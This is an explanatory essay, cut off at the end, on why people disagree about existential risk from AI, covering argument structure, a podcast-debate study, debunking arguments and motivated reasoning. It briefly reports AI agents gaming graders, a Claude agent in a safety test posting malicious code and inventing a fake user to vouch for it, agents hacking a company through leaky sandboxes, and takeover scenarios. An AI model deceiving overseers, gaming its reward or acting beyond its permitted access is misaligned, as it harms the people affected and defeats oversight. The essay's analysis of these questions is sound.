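# Explaining disagreement about AI risk by the psychology of the disputants: motivated reasoning, expertise and the limits of debunking arguments

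## The dispute over AI risk and the idea of explaining a belief by its causes

Existential risk from AI is the risk that artificial intelligence causes human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Researchers, company heads and commentators disagree widely about its size. Some put the probability at around one in two, others so close to zero that they see nothing to worry about. Many of them also attribute the opposing view to money, fear, status or group loyalty, either alongside an argument about AI or in place of one.

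Here, "the concerned" are people who think the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI is high, and "the sceptics" are people who think it is very low. Many people fall in between.

Paul Christiano is clearly among those concerned about AI risk. He helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and he recently joined the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reported that at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 he said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) recorded his explanation that in a takeover, AI systems would pursue goals and run the world as humans run it now, and a person who tried to stop them would get as far as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought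 it reasonably likely that many people would die. If development goes on as fast as it can, he put the chance within three years at "something like a coin flip".

Among the sceptics, Yann LeCun has perhaps the strongest credentials. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. Forlini (2026) reported on 1 October, in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that LeCun was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The psychologist Steven Pinker restated his scepticism even closer to Christiano's lecture, on 23 November, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). Two months earlier, in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), he had called most of the doom scenarios "preposterous" while granting that AI has real dangers.

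### Where the two sides part

People concerned about AI risk have a fairly standard argument. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) set it out in *The Problem*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about AI for many years. They argue that AI progress will not stop at the human level, that systems far above that level will very probably behave as if they have goals, that these goals will very probably be the wrong ones, and that building such systems would then be lethal. Sceptics have no equally standard reply because they reject different steps. The camps disagree mostly about three questions concerning AI itself: whether AI systems will have goals of their own, how fast their abilities will grow, and whether humans could correct their mistakes.

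Hinton told the Toronto audience that being intelligent and wanting what humans want are "two very different things". He and Christiano explained that training rewards a system for a high score, which it can sometimes get by gaming the grader, so a good score does not prove that the system is after what its makers intended. Christiano's example came from a safety test of Claude, a model made by the company Anthropic. As Field relates his account, a Claude agent posted malicious code on a site where programmers share software, and when the human maintainers got in its way, it made up a second user to vouch for the request.

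LeCun attributes incidents of this kind to bad engineering. He told Forlini that the OpenAI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 did exactly what people had asked of them, and that the "sandboxes", the closed environments that should have contained them, were leaky. Such incidents seem unlikely to settle the matter, since an agent that does harm while carrying out an assigned task fits both descriptions. In *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, Shermer (2026) introduced an interview with Pinker by asking the more general question of whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power at all.

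The question of how fast AI will transform the world offers the most to measure. The philosopher Dan Williams is a moderate sceptic, and Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, divides the fast view into three claims: AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, that feedback loop will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and those systems will transform the world very shortly afterwards. He accepts a good deal of this view. The length of software tasks that AI can complete half the time has doubled every three to four months since 2024. Superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accurate predictions, gave only a 2.3% chance that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did. But he doubts that impressive systems will transform the world within a few years, because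 changes on that scale have almost never happened so fast.

Other sceptics rely on the same point. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor class AI with electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal without becoming anything like a separate species. According to Park Ji-eun's Korean report *Yann LeCun: "AI rule over humanity is science fiction"* (2026), LeCun told a meeting in Seoul in October 2026 that AI develops gradually across many fields, so no superhuman system could suddenly appear and rule humanity. But doubts about speed do not by themselves show that the risk is tiny. Williams says that no sceptical argument he knows of is decisive, and that the people he disagrees with might be right.

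LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy also disagree about whether mistakes with AI can be corrected. Both discussed the question in long interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, and *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) compares their arguments. LeCun expects a game of cat and mouse, arguing that every technological breakthrough has led to countermeasures. He thinks advances in AI will spread quickly through the industry, and that a personal AI assistant will block manipulative messages from other AIs much as a spam filter blocks spam. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that it would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of bugs for a hundred years or more while modifying itself, and that no one could fix a mistake that had caused human extinction.

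The three questions depend on one another. If AI capabilities grow slowly, people have time to notice and correct wrong goals, and it matters much less whether a single failure is fatal. Koçak and colleagues found, for example, that four other disagreements between LeCun and Yampolskiy would disappear if the two men agreed on whether capabilities will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up.

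### An analysis of podcast debates

That comparison was one of several thousand. Koçak and colleagues studied what kind of disagreement the dispute over AI is, and the September 2026 revision of their paper covers 493 episodes of the podcast, from April 2018 to March 2026. They used language models to extract each guest's statements about AI risk, break them into conclusions and supporting premises, and label every premise by type. The models also filled in premises that a speaker's argument needed but left unstated. Of the conclusions, 209 concerned existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic.

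The researchers then made 9,182 pairs of arguments, each matching an optimistic argument with a pessimistic one from a different speaker. In 7,526 of these pairs, the conclusions contradicted each other. For each contradictory pair, the models looked for the premises that clashed and separated out the "root" clashes, those that would remain even if the speakers settled all the others. To judge whether a type of premise contributed disproportionately to disagreement, the researchers compared its share of the root clashes with its share of all the premises in the arguments.

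| Type of premise | What it is about | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | What leads to what | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | What will happen | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual | What is true now | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluative | What is good or bad | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Definitions make up the small remainder. So about two thirds of the root disagreements concern how the world works or what will happen next, and values come up less often than the speakers' own talk suggests. LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable. The abstract of an earlier version of *Why They Disagree* made the stronger claim that there was no significant disagreement on moral values, but values account for one root in nine, which is a small share but not a negligible one.

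Koçak and colleagues summarise the existential-risk debate as one of emergence versus design. Pessimists tend to treat AI as a process whose abilities and failures go beyond what its makers can foresee. Optimists tend to treat it as an artefact that its makers can anticipate and control, and some add that a machine designed by engineers rather than shaped by natural selection lacks the drives that would make it dangerous.

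The study covers guests of one technically minded podcast, who are not a sample of everyone who argues about AI. Language models sorted the arguments, although two human reviewers who checked 200 of the extracted arguments had no reservations about 196 of them. The most important limit for psychological explanations is that the researchers analysed the reasoning people expressed and, as they point out, make no claim about why people expressed it. A guest who adopted a forecast because it suited his career would be counted under "forecast", just like a guest who adopted it after ten years of study. The results therefore count against the crude explanation that the two sides simply want different things for humanity, but they do not show where the differing forecasts and causal beliefs came from.

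### Why the dispute invites psychology

Engineers can estimate how often a type of bridge collapses from past collapses, but no AI catastrophe has happened yet, and nobody would survive a complete one to record it. People therefore rely on credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. Someone with a credence of 0.2 in a catastrophe thinks it unlikely but would give up a lot to prevent it. According to Pinker, the blogger Scott Alexander, who is concerned about AI risk, has put the chance that AI will cause human extinction between one in five and one in three.

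Credences are hard to compare. Christiano's coin flip covers a takeover within three years, on the condition that nobody slows down. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, gives his figure for a much shorter period. In an interview the same month, Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports a one-in-three chance that an AI able to overthrow the government could exist within a year, again if nothing slows. These numbers are compatible because they are about different events. Credences are also hard to refute. If 2027 passes without a takeover, that would not show that a person who gave it 10% or 0.1% was mistaken.

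So facts correct opinions about AI risk more slowly than they correct opinions elsewhere, and the stakes give people plenty of reasons to care which opinion wins. Acting on a high credence in catastrophe can end a researcher's career or an industry's growth, while acting on a low one, if it is mistaken, could allow the catastrophe to happen. It is therefore natural to suspect that wishes and fears partly shape what people believe about the risk.

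The suspicion grows when able people look at the same evidence and reach very different conclusions, because one might expect them to agree if the evidence were driving their beliefs. Of the three researchers who shared the Turing Award, two are deeply worried and LeCun is not. Opinion also varies among experts more broadly. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which over half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment of humanity.

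That is too quick, because people who start from different causal pictures can each reason well from the same facts and still disagree. The podcast analysis suggests that a good part of the AI dispute is of this kind. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) remark in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it is hard to understand one worldview when committed to another. To someone who holds either worldview, an opponent reasoning carefully from unfamiliar premises can seem not to be reasoning.

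### Reasons, causes and Bulverism

Any attempt to explain a belief by psychology relies on a distinction between a reason for the belief and a cause of it. A reason is a consideration that makes the belief more likely to be true, while a cause is whatever led the person to hold it.

Suppose a woman lying in bed wonders whether she locked the front door and decides that she did. Her reason is that she remembers turning the key. But it is cold and she doesn't want to get up, which may be why the memory satisfied her so easily. Her reluctance would then be a cause of her belief but not a reason for it, because it has no bearing on whether the door is locked. The memory can be both a cause and a reason. Whether the door is locked doesn't depend on what went on in her head, so someone has to go downstairs and check.

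In the 1940s C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian apologist, coined the term "Bulverism" for assuming that an opponent is wrong and then using psychology to explain the error. He named it after an imaginary Ezekiel Bulver, who at the age of five heard his father argue, correctly, that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replied that his father only said so because he was a man, and Bulver concluded that refutation is an unnecessary part of argument. Lewis objected that a critic has to show *that* someone is wrong before explaining *why* he is wrong.

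Either side in the AI dispute can commit what C. S. Lewis called Bulverism, which is assuming that an opponent is wrong and then explaining what caused the error. Sceptics can say that people worried about AI have read too much science fiction, and worried people can say that sceptics own too many shares in AI companies. Neither explanation addresses what goals AI systems will have, how fast AI will advance, or whether people will be able to correct mistakes.

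Still, Lewis's rule does not dispose of every appeal to causes. If the woman in bed admitted that she would have "remembered" the key on any cold night, locked door or not, she ought to trust her belief less, and nobody would have had to assume that the door was open. Philosophers call reasoning of this kind a debunking argument. In its barest form it has three lines:

1. X caused the belief.
2. X has no connection with whether the belief is true.
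3. So the belief is unjustified.

Bulver assumes from the start that his opponent is wrong, whereas a debunking argument begins with how the belief was formed. It concludes only that the belief is unjustified, and an unjustified belief can still be true.

The first line is a causal claim about somebody's mind or career, so it needs evidence. A person who says that salaries explain the sceptics' views, or that a social circle explains the views of the concerned, should be able to point to something that would be different if the salary or the circle had played no part. This test comes first because the other two lines do not apply if X did not cause the belief. Philosophers disagree about whether the conclusion follows once the cause is established.

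## How each side explains the other's beliefs by motives

Suppose everyone at a charity that warns about AI says human extinction is likely, and a critic attributes this to money. He might mean that the staff are lying for the salary. He might mean that they believe it, but only because the salary makes weak evidence look strong to them, which is self-deception, or motivated reasoning. Or he might mean that only people who already believed it applied for the jobs. In that case, the money hasn't changed anyone's mind, and the pattern is a selection effect.

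Different facts would count against each version. If the staff make the same predictions in private, to people they have no reason to impress, they are probably not lying, though they may be deceiving themselves. If they held the belief for years before anyone paid them for it, the salary did not produce it, although it could be why they still hold it. Selection looks unlikely if new recruits have the same mix of opinions as the rest of their field. People who explain their opponents' beliefs by motives seldom say which version they mean, and some shift from one to another.

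### Money and regulation

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and AI entrepreneur with a large following as a teacher, has drawn up perhaps the fullest list of motives for alarm. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter to his newsletter's readers, he asked why people who know AI well warn of extinction and takeover, which he considers closer to science fiction than to science. He named five incentives:

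- Companies that train large models have pressed governments to put heavy rules on their competitors, including those who release "open" models that anyone can download.
- Some entrepreneurs use the danger to excite investors, since a technology that could destroy the world must be worth a lot.
- Fear is a cheap way to get people talking about a person or a company.
- It allows a company to promise that its own AI will be the safe one, or a legislator to promise protection that others have callously refused.
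- Anyone who persuades lawmakers to impose rules on AI developers can then sell them help with compliance. Ng pointed to a prominent backer of SB-1047, a proposed Californian safety law.

The items about investors and competitors sound like charges of lying, or at least of saying things for effect, since someone can use a danger to raise money without believing in it.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on technology, has pressed the first item hardest. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as quoted in The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Regulatory capture usually means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks means that a leading company frightens the government into passing rules that only a leading company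 can easily follow. He renewed the charge after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan on 30 November 2026 for mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help to develop the next. Sacks called the requirements "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and said they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

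This accusation is easier to check than most, because it depends on who would pay. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that Amodei had already answered an earlier round of it in August. He said that many of the rules Anthropic had supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to the most advanced models. If a bill does contain such limits, small firms would not face the fixed costs and the alleged strategy would not work. The exemptions might not last, though, because safety advocates also worry about small models that users can download and strip of their safeguards, as VandeHei and Allen note.

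The companies' actions at their own expense are also evidence of their motives. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. That delay has a real cost, but a small one compared with the value of a market without competitors. VandeHei and Allen also cite reporting that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones. This seems to be stronger evidence, at least against the charge of lying, because one would not expect engineers to repeat a sales pitch to each other.

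Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that the people with the most to lose from a slowdown were lobbying hardest for regulation. A believer in regulatory capture would explain this puzzle by saying that they expect to gain more than they lose. But capture doesn't require insincerity, because a company head can believe that AI is dangerous and also notice that rules against the danger would hurt his rivals. Kahn, who takes Amodei's side on regulation, concedes that big restaurant chains probably find food-safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, but he thinks the public is better off with the rules.

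In 2023 the editors of the scientific journal *Nature* also accused people worried about AI of serving the industry. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, quotes their editorial, which compared the warnings to a magician's "sleight of hand" that draws attention away from the real issues. The editors thought the image of AI as an all-powerful machine helps technology firms because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". Sacks, by contrast, thinks alarm benefits the industry because it brings regulation. Both could be right about different companies or different years. Still, an executive asking Congress for a power to block his own training runs is hard to reconcile with the editors' explanation.

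The philosopher Huw Price replied to the editorial by citing a rule of risk management, that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone may ignore it. His example was the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers at the company that supplied its booster rockets warned that cold weather would damage the rubber seals. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their recommendation to delay, and managers overruled them. The shuttle exploded after launch, killing its crew of seven. Price concluded that people with interests at stake will often attack the character of whoever brings a warning, and that institutions should disregard such attacks unless they bear on the credibility of the advice. He thought the most charitable explanation for the editorial was that the editors had overlooked the rule.

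The rule does make it harder to dismiss a warning by suspecting the motives behind it. But it makes an exception for credibility, and Price relies on the estimates of leading AI scientists to show that the probability of disaster is not tiny. A motive that distorted those estimates would bear on their credibility. So the editors could have accepted his rule and kept their accusation if they had evidence that the motive was at work, rather than just a general remark about who benefits.

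History also counts against one form of the money explanation. *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, a blog post from 2018, answered the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, who had treated fear of AI as a product of Silicon Valley. The theory came from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was not then part of the technology industry. The philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before the technology magnates did. Industry money therefore did not create the belief, though it could still explain why some companies took it up later.

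Another objection to the sincerity of company heads is that they keep building AI. In 2023 many researchers and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that executives who thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should shut down their data centres at once. This is a fair test for an executive who thinks the danger is that close. But one who expects it from systems several years away, or who believes a less careful rival would take their place, could keep building and still have signed the statement sincerely.

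The corresponding charge against the sceptics is that their interests keep them from seeing the danger. Roman Yampolskiy, who disagrees with LeCun about whether anyone could control a superintelligence, made this charge in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), which sorted sceptics into six types. Most concern knowledge: people with no training in AI safety, experts in some other branch of AI, and people who have not read the literature or have met only weak versions of the argument. The last type concerns motives. He argued that people whose careers, funding and stock options depend on AI going ahead without obstruction will find it very hard to accept that it may be unsafe.

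He combined two accusations, lying and self-deception. He compared the AI industry to tobacco companies that assured the public cigarettes were safe and to oil companies that denied the link between fuel and climate change "despite knowing better", which suggests lying. He also cited the novelist Upton Sinclair's remark about how hard it is to make a man understand something if his salary depends on his not understanding it, which describes self-deception. To support the accusation of lying, a critic would need something like the tobacco industry's internal documents, in which staff contradicted what their companies told the public, while the accusation of self-deception would require showing that sceptics' opinions follow their financial interests.

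Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also rely on Sinclair in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die* lists the incentives they attribute to people who press ahead with AI: riches, the glory of invention and the satisfaction of solving hard puzzles. This explanation doesn't fit Pinker, a psychologist who is as firm a sceptic as anyone though his salary does not depend on AI. It also doesn't fit Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who call for limits on AI though they have about as much to gain from it as anyone alive.

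Protecting research budgets is another possible financial motive. In past slumps, known as AI winters, funders withdrew after grand predictions failed, so an academic who remembers them has a professional reason to play down talk of superintelligence. She may do so sincerely, because such caution easily becomes a habit. But if budgets were the main cause of academics' scepticism, it should have faded once the field had more money than it could easily spend.

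Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) raised the question of hypocrisy on both sides of the dispute over regulatory capture. Sacks and others on the White House AI team come from wealthy technology circles, and Anthropic talks of "appropriate fear" while raising billions to advance AI. Even if either side is hypocritical, it may still be right about AI and about the rules it proposes.

### Attention and status

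Ng thinks attention gradually makes people more alarmist about AI. He wrote in The Batch that he had seen people start with mild statements about its dangers, receive praise or other rewards, and escalate over time. Such people may come to believe everything they say, which would make this self-deception. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, a summary of a paper by academic ethicists, uses the harsher phrase "spotlight-seeking luminaries" and also blames the reporters who invite them.

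The remark about reporters suggests a selection effect. If journalists prefer to interview whoever is most frightened, the public will hear a lot of alarm even if most experts are calm and nobody has changed their mind to become famous. It would then be a mistake to explain any particular speaker's belief by a desire for attention. Answering a survey doesn't bring publicity, so a wish for it can hardly explain why so many AI researchers took the risk seriously in the 2024 survey of their field.

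Warning about AI risk in those years also hurt people's reputations, at least among outsiders. Yampolskiy collected the words that critics had used for people like him, including "crypto-religious", "paranoid", "technophobic" and "AI weenies", the last from a talk by the web developer Maciej Cegłowski. This weakens the status explanation but doesn't rule it out, because contempt from outsiders can raise a person's standing within a small group.

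Status can also discourage people from worrying. A junior researcher who hears senior colleagues laugh at the idea of extinction may drop it from her talk to avoid looking foolish. At that point she is only keeping quiet, but if she then persuades herself that her seniors must know best, she has changed her belief to match what was safe to say. One sign that embarrassment keeps researchers quiet would be that they report much higher probabilities of extinction in confidence than in public. If the two agree, embarrassment has little effect on what they say publicly.

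Yampolskiy also cited pride as a motive, drawing on Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risks. A machine that outperforms people threatens their sense of worth, and Baum thought this could be a significant reason for some to reject information about superintelligence even if it is true. This is plausible for people who take pride in their intellect, but less so for sceptics who happily expect AI to surpass humans and deny only that it will turn on them.

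Yampolskiy's list of types also includes the professional sceptic, who belongs to an organisation devoted to scepticism. His example is Michael Shermer, who founded one. Here too, selection is a more likely explanation than self-deception, since people who enjoy doubting extraordinary claims are the ones who join. Shermer's stated reason for doubt, however, was that doomsday scenarios depend on a long series of conditions and fail if any one of them fails. His temperament may explain why he went looking for that argument, but it has no bearing on how many conditions the scenarios depend on.

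### Group loyalty

Critics often compare people worried about AI risk to a religious movement. Price mentions a 2023 *Washington Post* article on AI safety at elite universities that quoted critics to whom the claims "sound closer to a religion than research". The comparison suggests that members take the belief from people they admire and keep it because their friends hold it. A group can also become more confident without such loyalty. If one member adopts another's estimate out of respect, and a third treats the two as independent opinions, confidence rises although nobody has learned anything about AI. People who found the arguments convincing are also more likely to have joined the group.

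The group explanation would be weaker if people outside the circle studied the arguments and reached similar conclusions, or if members disagreed openly and remained welcome. The 2024 survey of researchers also provides some evidence against it, since most of the field has never belonged to any movement about AI risk.

Sceptics belong to groups too, and Amodei himself used this to explain their views when he answered his critics in August. As Kahn reports, he said that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to see all regulation as a brake on technology that ends in regulatory capture, while people "outside of this bubble" see it as a limit on corporate power. He added that both views are too simple and that everything depends on what the regulation contains. Ng stated his own attachments in The Batch, where he described himself as "strongly pro the AI community" and strongly in favour of open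 source, and he encouraged others to be as open about their motives.

Distrust of regulation can't be the whole explanation for scepticism about extinction from AI, because some who dismiss the idea want more regulation. *Nature*'s editors, for example, called for action on the harms AI causes now. The libertarian explanation fits a person who resists safety rules in every industry much better than one who resists them only for AI, who presumably has a reason specific to AI.

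Yampolskiy wrote that critics of AI safety "dismiss or bring into doubt" the scientific consensus of the AI safety community, and he compared the more extreme of them to people who deny climate change. But concern about AI is a large part of why people enter AI safety, so the field's consensus partly reflects who joined. Yampolskiy acknowledged that evidence about future superintelligence is weaker than evidence about existing systems, so "skepticism" is a fairer word than "denial" for doubts about superintelligence. In a follow-up survey, also called *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) classified doubts by "the type of mistaken thinking involved". This classification is useful only to a reader who already has grounds to think the doubts are mistaken.

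### Fear and comfort

In September 2026 Sacks told an interviewer that fears of AI were turning into a panic, as CBS News reported in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Anyone who calls something a panic grants that people are sincerely frightened but accuses them of fooling themselves.

A more elaborate version starts from general pessimism. People are often hopeful about their own lives but pessimistic about society, and they tend to distrust unfamiliar technology because they value what they already have more than what they might get. Intelligent people can then build arguments to support the feeling. This could explain much of the public's unease about AI, but it explains specialists' worries less well, because AI is familiar to them and many entered the field because they loved it. Someone who longs for the medical advances AI may bring, and still concludes that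 building it is too dangerous, has reached a conclusion he didn't want. A critic who suspects pessimism should therefore check whether the person is also pessimistic about other technologies.

The opposite suspicion is that the sceptics can't bear the truth. Yampolskiy mentions optimism bias, the tendency to underestimate one's own exposure to misfortune, and quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on people who immediately object when they first hear about AI risk. Russell thought that some of their objections could charitably be called wishful thinking and that others had more substance. A related suggestion is that some people deny the danger to relieve their anxiety about it. Others may find the danger unreal because they can picture it only as a scene from a film, but that is a failure of imagination rather than a motive.

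Yudkowsky and Soares come close to explaining disagreement by emotional avoidance. They argue that an AI would not create a future full of flourishing people, because that is not the most efficient way to satisfy its strange purposes. They say they could end the chapter there, but that in their experience "this bitter pill is often hard for people to swallow". The passage annoyed at least one reader on LessWrong, a forum where many people concerned about AI risk write. In *Is there not legitimate disagreement about this premise of IABI,ED?*, the reader objected that authors who attribute disagreement to emotional avoidance leave no room for honest dissent. The reader said that if Yudkowsky and Soares consider the premise obvious, they should call it an assumption and let readers judge the conclusions on that basis.

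Another member replied that the book accuses no particular reader of anything. In this member's view, the authors think they have said enough, know that readers are fallible, and go on to answer the common counterarguments. This defence is partly right, because writers who answer counterarguments have not substituted psychology for argument. But the phrase "bitter pill" assumes that the claim it describes is true, and that is open to dispute. The same member granted that it is less clear whether an AI with strange purposes might still leave room for humans to flourish, even if that did not serve those purposes best. Another commenter observed that sceptics reject an earlier step, since they don't accept that an AI trained on human writing would be so alien.

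If comfort were the main cause of scepticism about AI risk, sceptics should be relaxed about other catastrophes, but some are not. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* cited the existing pandemic, the imminent threat of nuclear war and the changing climate as reasons to doubt that AI should come first.

### Commitment to past statements

Ng's final explanation, which requires no continuing reward, is what psychologists call commitment and consistency bias. He thinks that once people have taken a few steps towards alarm, they feel obliged to stay consistent with what they said before. A person who has predicted disaster for ten years, and perhaps chosen a career because of it, would find it painful to announce that the danger was small. The same must hold for a person who has spent ten years calling the danger nonsense. This is self-deception again, and it explains why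 people keep a belief rather than how they came to it.

Public changes of mind count against explaining beliefs by motives. Yampolskiy remarks that Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist he classes as a sceptic, was an early leader in AI safety. Forecasters who revise their published estimates as evidence comes in also weaken such explanations, unless they revise only in the direction their friends approve of.

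### Suspecting both camps

Another explanation applies the same psychology to both camps. On this view, both consist mostly of honest people whose small preferences influence them at each stage of a long argument: which evidence they look up, how strictly they judge it and whose opinion they trust. People concerned about AI risk may want to be proved right, or to belong to the few who saw the danger coming, while sceptics may want their work to be good for the world. These pressures need not be equal, and many of the concerned are technology enthusiasts who would be delighted by a sound argument that AI is safe. If people with no stake and no friends in either camp read the arguments and divided in much the same way, motives would probably not be the main source of the disagreement.

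The two writers who searched most thoroughly for their opponents' motives, Yampolskiy and Ng, were both uneasy about doing so. Yampolskiy wrote that AI risk sceptics are "very smart, ethical human beings" and asked readers not to infer otherwise from his paper. In The Batch, Ng said that it is hard to guess the motives behind any specific person's actions. Knowing them helps him empathise with people and predict what they will do, but he prefers to argue about a policy's effects and thinks that arguments on the substance carry the most weight in the end.

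Almost every explanation offered for one camp has a counterpart for the other:

| Alleged cause | Said of the concerned | Said of the sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Money and regulation | Alarm attracts investors and brings in rules that hurt smaller rivals | Pay, funding and shares depend on AI going ahead without restrictions |
| Attention and status | Predicting disaster wins publicity and lets people play the saviour | Building AI brings glory, and worrying about it looks foolish |
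| Group loyalty | They share the faith of a close circle | They side with the AI community or with opponents of regulation |
| Fear or comfort | They are panicking, or gloomy about the future in general | They can't face an unpleasant truth |
| Past statements | They have predicted disaster too often to back down | They have dismissed the danger too often to back down |

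## What motivated reasoning is and how it can be shown

Motivated reasoning is harder to prove than lying because the person accused of it is sincere. Psychologists in a laboratory can use methods that critics of LeCun or Christiano can't, such as randomly assigning which conclusion people will want, and they still disagree about how often they have found motivated reasoning.

The standard account comes from Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), a review of several decades of experiments. Kunda distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer, whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. Most researchers now use "motivated reasoning" only for cases where the directional goal prevails.

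A person can want both to be accurate and to reach a particular conclusion. In an experiment that Kunda described, volunteers watched a taped discussion among three people, one of whom they expected to date. They paid more attention to that person and remembered more about them, presumably because they wanted to know what the date would be like. They also liked that person better than the other two, presumably because they wanted the date to go well, and their closer attention did not prevent this bias.

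Kunda also argued that people can't simply believe what they like. They try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and they accept the conclusion they want only if they manage it. Everything in the case may be true, but they don't notice that their wish influenced which statements came to mind. Kunda called this the "illusion of objectivity", a phrase she borrowed. In one study, experimenters led some students to think that introversion helps academic success, and others to think that extraversion does. Most of the students were extraverts. Those in the first group rated themselves as less extraverted than those in the second, but they still saw themselves as extraverts.

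### Search, recall and scrutiny

Suppose an engineer at an AI company reads that a model deceived its supervisors during a test, and she wishes it weren't true. She looks for replies to the test and stops when she finds a reassuring one. She remembers past false alarms more easily than alarms that proved right. She checks the test's method line by line, though she would have skimmed it if the model had passed. A campaigner who has warned about AI for years could do the same in the opposite direction.

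These three steps are selective search, selective recall and uneven scrutiny, and the evidence is better for some than for others. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) reviews that evidence. People tend to seek out information that suits them, and researchers have found this even in clinical psychologists making a diagnosis. But the strength of the tendency varies a lot between studies, and people sometimes look for unwelcome information to argue against it. The effect on memory is small. A person may want to forget an awkward fact, or may remember it well because she has worked out an answer to it. If forgetting and remembering can both count as signs of motivated reasoning, neither is very good evidence of it.

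The clearest evidence of motivated reasoning comes from experiments in which people scrutinize unwelcome findings more harshly than welcome ones. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two studies, one finding that executions deter crime and one finding that they don't. Each group was harder on the methods of the study it disagreed with, citing small samples or missing controls. In a later experiment by Sherman and Kunda, people read a study linking caffeine to the progress of a serious disease. Those with a reason to dislike its conclusion listed fewer strengths in its methods than the others did, though they still rated the strong parts above the weak ones.

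Scrutiny can be uneven in two ways. A person may apply different standards to welcome and unwelcome evidence, or she may apply the same standards but work harder on the unwelcome evidence. The second is very hard to notice in oneself. A sceptic who finds three real flaws in an alarming paper about AI has reasoned well about that paper. His mistake, if he has made one, was not looking for flaws in a reassuring paper. Intelligence may not help much here. Kunda suspected that a strong wish to be accurate could even increase the bias in someone who also wanted to reach a particular conclusion, because thinking harder produces more arguments for that conclusion, but in 1990 nobody had seriously tested this.

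It is less clear what triggers motivated reasoning. Hutmacher and colleagues discuss a coffee drinker who reads that coffee is unhealthy. She may resist the claim because she enjoys the taste or because being a coffee drinker is part of how she sees herself. Some psychologists think narrow interests matter only when they touch a person's identity. If they are right, an AI researcher's shares would bias him less than his view of himself as someone who builds useful things. Hutmacher and colleagues regard the question as open.

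### Lying, confirmation bias and different starting points

Observers can easily mistake a motivated reasoner for a liar. A commenter on the forum post *Why Motivated Reasoning?* applied this to disputes over alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. The commenter argued that work on alignment seldom produces a result that proves anyone wrong. Everybody has thought about the questions for a long time and feels sure of the answers, so they conclude that their opponents must be lying or haven't thought about them.

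Confirmation bias is closer to motivated reasoning, since it too makes people favour one side of the evidence. But it makes them favour what they already believe, whether or not they like it. Someone who expects and dreads an AI takeover may seize on every new sign that it is coming. That would be confirmation bias, because her wish for a long life would push her the other way. People like her, whose beliefs and wishes conflict, are useful for telling the two biases apart. But she may also want to have been right, so motivated reasoning could still explain her behaviour.

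It is hardest to separate motivated reasoning from an honest difference in priors. A prior is the credence someone has before a new piece of evidence arrives. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising credences, says to turn the prior into odds and multiply the odds by the evidence's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Take two people who both read a report that is three times as probable if AI will cause an existential catastrophe as it is if AI won't:

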